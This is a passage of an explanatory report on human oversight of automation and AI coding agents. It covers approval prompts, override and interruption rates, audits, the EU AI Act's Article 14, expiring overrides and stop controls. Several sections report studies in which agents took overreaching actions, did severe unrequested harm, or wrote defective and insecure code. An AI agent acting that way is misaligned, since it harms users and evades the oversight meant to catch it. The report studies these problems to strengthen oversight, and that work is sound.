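A third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group blocked only 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Yan later recruited extra people directly into this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

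Feedback may help people catch an agent's errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a "silent defect", an error that passed the automatic checks. People missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. After the first three tasks, they learned how well their solutions had done. They caught 28% of the defects before this feedback and 51% after it, although practice may have contributed to the improvement.

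Alertness may also wear off quickly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. The numbers are small, and the two sets of tasks only partly overlapped. Still, someone who approves a harmful command at work may not find out for weeks, if ever, so they don't get the feedback or the scare that might make them more alert.

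### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual damage in Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severe harm meant at least the equivalent of deleting rows from a production database. Anthropic found severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

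These are shares of flagged sessions, so they may be a poor guide to all sessions. Suppose there are 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain severe harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though severe harm is equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions it flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule out that different flagging rates produced the gap.

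Users also chose their own mode. Developers who work on production systems may prefer manual approval because a mistake would be serious, and their sessions would then contain more severe harm whichever mode they used. People may also give auto mode longer and more ambitious jobs, which could bias the results in the opposite direction.

In Manual mode, commands covered by a standing permission also run without a prompt, whereas auto mode sets aside the broadest of these permissions. Some of the harmful commands in the "manual" sessions may therefore have run without anyone seeing them. If so, the figures compare auto mode with manual approval as people have configured it, including whatever they told the agent not to ask about. That comparison is fair for a company choosing a default, but it is weaker evidence of how well a person who reads the prompts can catch harmful commands.

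### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they more often let the agent run without manual approval, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed sessions of users who had signed up since September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for experienced users. A turn begins when the agent starts working on a message and ends when the agent finishes or asks something, or when the user stops it.

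Anthropic interprets this as people changing their strategy from approving each step to watching for trouble. It therefore advises regulators not to require human approval of every action, because it thinks such a rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The data fit that reading but don't establish it. Both trends are averages over all users with a given amount of experience, so the people who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. People who dislike the product leave before their 750th session. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that new users approve actions one by one partly because that was the default setting at the time.

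The common reasons for interrupting an agent also have little to do with preventing harm. Anthropic's own model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group (32%), users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds.

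Interruption works well when an agent goes wrong slowly, because the user can notice and stop it after losing only a few minutes' work. It is nearly useless against a command that deletes something in half a second. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through its public API were irreversible, but approval beforehand matters most for those actions.

Wu and colleagues found no evidence that developers who give agents more freedom make up for it by being more careful elsewhere. Greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review in 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type they tested, and it wasn't associated with using more safeguards. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference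 that could easily be due to chance. These findings rely on developers' own reports of what they do.

Independent logs give a similar picture of frequent correction. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and after about 46% of turns they complained, corrected the agent or reported a failure. How often people override an agent therefore depends heavily on what they are overriding:

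| What people can reject | How often they do |
|---|---|
| A single command or other action | 3% of permission prompts |
| Work in progress | About 4% to 9% of turns |
| A plan | 39% of plans |
| The result of a turn | About 46% of turns |

The rows come from different groups of users and count different things, but the contrast is too large to be explained by those differences alone. Developers readily reject work that isn't what they wanted, but they seldom refuse an individual command.

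Frequent pushback from users doesn't guarantee secure code. In sessions where the agent wrote more than 99% of the code, users pushed back about as often as in other sessions. Yet those sessions introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a user can easily notice a misplaced button and still miss an insecure login page.

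Fewer interventions can also be a sign that the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

### Switching off the check

Plant operators often switch off or clamp an automated controller and lose its intended benefit, whereas users of coding agents tend to leave the agent running and switch off its approval prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 began with the prompts off, and 62% of users had at some time turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about a command. Nearly half had standing permissions broad enough to cover almost anything the agent might run. Trębacz and colleagues describe the same behaviour among Codex users, including a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own staff.

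Operators and developers may both simply be removing an obstacle. For operators, the obstacle is a controller they don't trust, and for developers, it is the approval prompt that holds up the agent's work.

Approval prompts can take a lot of time for what they prevent. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to answer. People who catch 13.6% of the dangerous requests will answer about 73,500 prompts, which takes about 100 hours, for each dangerous request they stop. That could still be worthwhile if the command would have wiped a customer database, but a developer who has never seen a dangerous request has no way of knowing that the time is worthwhile.

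Accepting an AI agent's approval prompt without reading it is more like dismissing a drug alert than switching a controller to manual. Turning the prompts off altogether is like disabling a plant's safety device.

Knowing about the risks of agents doesn't seem to be enough to keep people attentive. Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after they controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm if it failed also approved most types of action without close review more often than other developers.

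## How to measure overrides and limit the harmful ones

The EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output "in any particular situation". They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. The Act requires both powers only "as appropriate and proportionate".

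These rules do not apply yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

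A program that only optimises a refinery's output will probably not count as high-risk. Under the amending regulation, an AI system is a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and systems meant solely to improve performance do not qualify. The European Commission must write separate requirements for AI in machinery that reflect those of the Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

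Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system from the rules. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines.

Article 14 doesn't specify how well overseers must perform, and the official standards that might specify it are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk AI, which covers quality management.

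### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and argued that most people can't provide the oversight these policies assume. Some of the policies restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, but an agency can avoid that restriction by having someone sign off on each decision. Others stress that staff may use their own judgment. Seven call for "meaningful" oversight, but none defines it precisely.

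Green was writing about the Act's first draft and similar policies, but his evidence bears on most of what the final Article 14 expects of overseers:

| What Article 14 expects overseers to be able to do | Earlier research, according to Green |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits | People are bad at judging how accurate an algorithm's predictions are |
| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Over-reliance persists even after training and explicit instructions to check |
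| Interpret its output correctly | Explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more |
| Override its output | Laypeople and public servants tend to override in ways that make results worse |

He argues that oversight rules can therefore do harm. They make a faulty algorithm seem safe enough to adopt, and they shift the blame for its errors from the officials who bought it to the employee who failed to catch them.

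Green's claim about overrides is too broad. It fits most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city, but the judge in Dane County made fewer errors than the PSA would have made alone. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, is also evidence for human oversight. Workers who had an algorithm's help made investigation decisions with smaller gaps by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than the algorithm was estimated to produce alone, although some of the estimates are imprecise.

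Green doesn't want governments to leave decisions to algorithms either. He proposes that an agency first publish evidence that its algorithm is suitable and that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval. His proposal is reasonable even if people oversee algorithms better than he thinks, because results vary so much between settings.

### What effective oversight requires

More recently, Langer and colleagues propose four conditions for oversight to succeed. The overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, control over her own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. The Lion Air pilots had switches that could have stopped MCAS, but they lacked the facts they needed to know they should use them. A developer who approves every prompt without reading it has the power and often the facts, but has stopped trying to catch errors.

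*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also requires that overseers know they are allowed to override the system and that their training include cases in which it is known to be wrong. If the organisation measures how many cases overseers process, it should also make sure that overriding doesn't hurt their careers.

The four conditions make a useful checklist, but meeting them doesn't prove that oversight works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the 2024 framework for effective oversight did not empirically validate a universal test. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this: taking over when the system fails, detecting and correcting its errors, and correcting its errors while leaving its good decisions alone. An organisation has to check its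 staff's decisions to find out which of these they achieve.

### A worked audit

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 decisions, each of them right or wrong, and staff override 300. Auditors check all 300 overrides and find that 180 corrected an error and 120 spoiled a right decision. They also check a random sample of 500 from the other 9,700 decisions and find five errors, or 1%. If the rest are like the sample, about 97 errors went uncaught:

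| | System was wrong | System was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overrode it | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Staff let it stand | about 97 | about 9,603 | 9,700 |
| Total | about 277 | about 9,723 | 10,000 |

Oversight reduced the number of errors to about 217 from what would otherwise have been about 277. The 217 included 97 errors that staff missed and 120 that they introduced. Staff caught 180 of the 277, a catch rate of 65%.

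The net gain is 180 − 120 = 60 fewer errors. The auditors could have calculated this from the overrides alone, because the uncaught errors would have happened with or without oversight. An organisation can skip the sample if it only wants to know whether overriding helped, but it needs the sample to estimate the catch rate and how many errors remain.

Five errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% range for the error rate in the unchecked decisions is about 0.3% to 2.3%, so staff missed between about 32 and 225 errors. The catch rate could be from 44% to 85%, and the total number of remaining errors from about 150 to 345. If the auditors checked 2,000 decisions and found 20 errors, the range for the catch rate would narrow to roughly 55% to 75%. The net gain of 60 has no sampling error because the auditors checked every override, but the next 300 overrides could turn out differently.

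Auditors' mistakes can matter more than sample size. If auditors mark one correct decision in 100 as wrong, they will report about five errors in a sample of 500 that contains none. A second auditor should therefore recheck every apparent error. Neither auditor should know whether staff overrode the decision, because they might side with a colleague.

One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. With these numbers, overriding is worthwhile unless a false override does more than 1.5 times (180 ÷ 120) as much harm as an uncorrected error.

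An organisation shouldn't set a target for the override rate. Green reports that some official guidance treats decisions as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. But a perfect overseer of this system would override only the 277 wrong decisions out of 10,000, or 2.8%. If a regulator expected a rate of 10%, the overseer would also have to override 723 correct ones.

### Planted test cases

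Random samples usually miss rare dangers. If staff let five dangerous decisions through among the 9,700, a sample of 500 would miss all five about three times in four. Auditors can instead plant dangerous cases among the ordinary ones and count how many the staff stop. If staff stop 40 of 50 planted cases, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%.

The planted cases must be harmless if someone approves them. Anthropic's test of coding agents did this by changing only the command that the tester saw. The cases must also resemble the dangers that matter, because people who notice a command to delete a database may still miss a subtle leak of private data.

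Planting test cases can change how overseers behave. In this example, the fifty planted cases would outnumber the five real dangers ten to one, and people who often see danger may look harder for it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* raises a related problem in court experiments, where a judge's response to an algorithm may depend on how the researchers set up the experiment. Experimenters in other fields deal with such effects by treating a larger share of cases in some groups than in others. An auditor could similarly plant many cases for some overseers and few for others. If those who get few catch a smaller share, the average catch rate overstates how well overseers do in ordinary work.

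An organisation may welcome this extra alertness. Programmers caught more silent defects after learning how their earlier solutions had performed, so telling overseers about the planted cases they missed could work as training. The organisation would have to keep planting cases, because the alertness may wear off.

### Honouring some overrides at random

Some overrides are hard for an auditor to judge, such as a price cut whose effect depends on what customers do next. A company can measure the value of these overrides by applying a random selection of them and ignoring the rest. The car-parts retailer described by George Mason University randomized by store, and Huelden and colleagues randomized by product at Zalando.

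If the company applied the method to the 300 overrides in the audit, it would see about 60 errors among the 150 it honoured and about 90 among the 150 it ignored. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% range of roughly 9 to 31. The test would cause about 30 extra errors, because the company would be ignoring overrides that would mostly have helped.

That trade-off may be acceptable for clothes or car parts but not for dangerous machinery. Secretly ignoring overrides of a high-risk AI system would also be hard to reconcile with Article 14, which requires that the overseer be able to reverse the system's output. Even in a shop, buyers who discover that half of their overrides do nothing may stop thinking carefully about them.

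Where a company can't ignore overrides, it can randomise who makes the decisions. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) studies college advisers who work with an algorithm. It suggests randomly assigning advisers to students to help separate the effect of the advisers' judgment from that of the tool. It also recommends that researchers keep the algorithm's outputs and descriptions of how the advisers used them.

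### Logs that show clamping

An audit of individual decisions doesn't reveal that operators have clamped a controller. For that, a plant needs to log every change to the limits and compare the range the controller has left with the range its designers intended. The ranges should be weighted by value. Suppose a program can move two setpoints by up to 10 units each, and a unit is worth $100 on one and $900 on the other. If operators cut the second range to one unit, the program still has 55% of its freedom on a simple average, but only 19% of its possible gain:

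$$\frac{100\times10+900\times1}{100\times10+900\times10}=19\%$$

Buildings can already log some of this automatically. Many use the BACnet standard, which ranks the commands sent to a device such as a valve, and the device follows the highest-ranking one. Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues explain in *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software* (2026) that software can read these ranked commands to see whether a manual override is in place. In one of their field tests, software checked the temperature settings of 250 heating and cooling units against the site's policy and found 30 cases outside the permitted range.

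For AI agents, the equivalent would be a log of standing permissions and of periods when approval prompts were off. A high approval rate means little if the riskiest commands never triggered a prompt.

### Splitting the results

An average can hide a group of good overrides. Suppose 100 of the 300 overrides concerned unfamiliar cases and 90 of those were right, while the other 200 concerned routine cases and only 90 were right. Overriding then prevented a net 80 errors in unfamiliar cases and added a net 20 in routine ones. Ending overrides in routine cases would raise the net number of errors prevented from 60 to 80.

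Comparing individual people requires much more data. If 20 people make 15 overrides each and one of them gets nine right, her true precision could be anywhere from 32% to 84%. She may also have had harder cases than her colleagues, unless the organisation assigned cases at random. Ranking staff on such figures would mostly reward luck and could make them afraid to override at all.

### Repairing what leads people to override

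The remedy depends on what the audit finds. If most overrides are right, the system needs repair. If most are wrong but concentrated in one type of case, it makes sense to restrict overrides in those cases. If people rarely override but miss most planted dangers, they need better conditions for checking.

Repairing faulty controllers has the best support from industrial practice, although no trial has isolated its effect. The Grangemouth refinery turned its optimiser back on after engineers fixed the controllers beneath it. Granderson and colleagues describe a smaller repair in a building where a heating valve kept swinging between fully open and fully closed. The temperature of the heated air varied between about 80°F and 115°F. Software moved the valve in two steps, recorded how the air temperature responded and calculated new settings for the controller. The next day the valve no longer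 swung.

Repairs take skilled people, and companies such as BP had to hire more of them. Making a controller imitate its operators, as Liveline's operator-trust term does, is cheaper, but it can reduce the improvement the controller was meant to provide.

### Overrides that expire

Some overrides are reasonable at first and do harm only because nobody cancels them. Cx Associates' *The Hand-Off-Auto (HOA) Switch and Efficiency* (2014) describes a consultant's visit to a cooling plant he knew to be efficient. He had received no alarms from it all summer, yet all four of its water pumps, rated at 70 horsepower combined, were in manual mode and running near full speed. An operator had apparently switched them over to deal with a problem, perhaps months earlier.

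The consultant suggested a button that overrides the automation for a limited time, such as 24 hours. A rough calculation shows how much energy this could save. In an ideal pump system, power rises with the cube of speed, so pumps running at 70% speed need about a third of full power. If the automation would have run these four pumps at 70% on average, manual mode wasted about 800 kWh a day, or more than 70,000 kWh over three months. An override that expired after a day would have limited the loss to about 800 kWh.

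He also considered an alarm for any equipment left in manual mode, but warned that operators already get more alarms than they can handle. Granderson and colleagues favour a compromise in which software flags overrides that have lasted too long and staff decide whether to release them. In their field test, a chilled-water valve had been fully open but still wasn't cooling the air enough. An override then partly closed the valve, which made the problem worse. The software diagnosed the override by the next morning and released it once an operator agreed.

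The valve opened fully again and the air got cooler. But the cooling had been inadequate before the override, so releasing the override didn't fix the original fault. The tests lasted only hours or days, and Granderson and colleagues report no energy savings from them. The evidence for expiring overrides is therefore one consultant's proposal and a demonstration that the software works.

Automatic expiry can be deadly if the override is protecting someone. A valve that a worker has closed before opening the pipe must stay closed until the worker reopens it. The Lion Air pilots' corrections in effect expired after a few seconds, because MCAS then pushed the nose down again. An override should expire only if automation can safely resume while nobody is paying attention.

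The same principle favours expiry for an AI agent's permissions, although here people switch off the approval prompts and leave the automation running. If a permission lasts for only one session, the prompts return in the next, with a few more interruptions for the user.

### Blocking overrides that are likely to be wrong

At Zalando, blocking the worse half of managers' discounts may have raised profit, while blocking the better half clearly lowered it. Blocking some overrides can therefore be better than banning them all, if the company can tell the good ones from the bad beforehand. Suppose a rule blocks 60 of the 120 wrong overrides in the audit and 18 of the 180 right ones. The net gain rises from 60 to 102, and the remaining errors fall from 217 to 175. The company would have to test the rule on new cases, because a rule fitted to these 300 overrides would perform better on them than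 on others.

The main danger is that the rule lacks the same information as the system. If a forecast doesn't include what a buyer has heard from a supplier, a rule based on it may count her override as a mistake even when she is right. A company could let her proceed after giving a reason or getting a colleague's agreement. Such requirements may not stop many overrides, though, as the hospital found when it required a pharmacist's password.

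Article 14 of the EU AI Act may rule out a firm block on overrides for high-risk AI systems, since overseers must be able to override the system "in any particular situation". The words "as appropriate and proportionate" might allow a block in some cases, but a company that relied on them would be taking a legal risk. The Act does not list setting clothing prices as a high-risk use.

### Fewer and weightier approvals

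People who have to check every AI decision may check them poorly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of computer scientists and psychologists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops recorded opinions and did not measure whether these approaches caught more errors.

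Developers reject Claude Code's plans far more often than its permission prompts, perhaps because people engage more with larger decisions. But Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant suggests that showing fewer prompts isn't enough.

The time saved has to go into better checks. In one hour, a person can answer 720 prompts at five seconds each or study 20 for three minutes each. Suppose an automated filter picks out 20 of the 720 actions, including 90% of the dangerous ones, and the person stops 80% of the dangerous actions she studies. Together they stop 72% of the dangerous actions, compared with about 14% for the testers who approved commands one by one. The 90% and 80% are invented, and the result depends heavily on the filter, because nobody reviews the actions it doesn't pick out.

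The person must also be able to stop the action by refusing it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes "mechanical" gates, which block an action until a condition is met, such as a signature being verified. A company can test its gate by refusing a harmless action and checking that it doesn't happen.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two qualified people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

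A second reviewer isn't always an improvement. Suppose two people with the abilities found in the audit check every decision independently, and either can override it. They catch about 243 of the 277 errors, up from 180 with one reviewer, but false overrides nearly double to about 239, so the net gain falls from 60 to about 4. Before counting her salary, the second reviewer is worth having only if an uncaught error does almost twice as much harm as a false override. That may well be true if the error leads to the arrest of an innocent person. But if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the benefit is smaller.

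### When the stop must remain unrestricted

A company should let staff stop a system without permission when the system could do severe or irreversible harm, stopping it leads to a safe state, and nobody can reliably predict which stops will be necessary. If a needless stop costs $10,000 and the accident it might prevent costs $10 million, stops are worthwhile even if only about one in 1,000 is needed. At that rate, an audit would probably find that none of the recent stops had been needed. A manager who then required permission for stops would save the company a little money in most years but lose it far more in a year when a delayed stop led to an accident.

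*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI systems that diagnose patients in sub-Saharan Africa. It argues that before hospitals buy such a system, they should ask whether a patient or clinician can stop its output from taking effect until a human professional has reviewed it. If not, the system falls below a basic standard, however accurate it is. The proposal lets people request a review but doesn't require one for every diagnosis, which matters where doctors are scarce. Delaying an urgent diagnosis can do harm, so the hospital also needs someone available to do the review.

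Designers have to decide in advance what safe state a system will enter when its automation is switched off. In the building systems that Granderson and colleagues describe, the optimising software sends the building's own controls a regular "heartbeat" signal. If the signal stops, those controls return to their built-in program, so switching off the optimiser doesn't leave the building without heating or cooling. An aircraft can't halt in flight, so a stop button for its automation is safe only if the pilots can fly without it.

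The right to stop a system shouldn't automatically include the right to switch off its safeguards. The Three Mile Island operators did serious damage by cutting back the emergency pumps. A plant can let any operator shut down the process immediately but require a second person's agreement to disable a working safety device. Similarly, anyone supervising an AI agent should be able to halt it at once, but it should be harder to turn off the program that checks the agent's commands.
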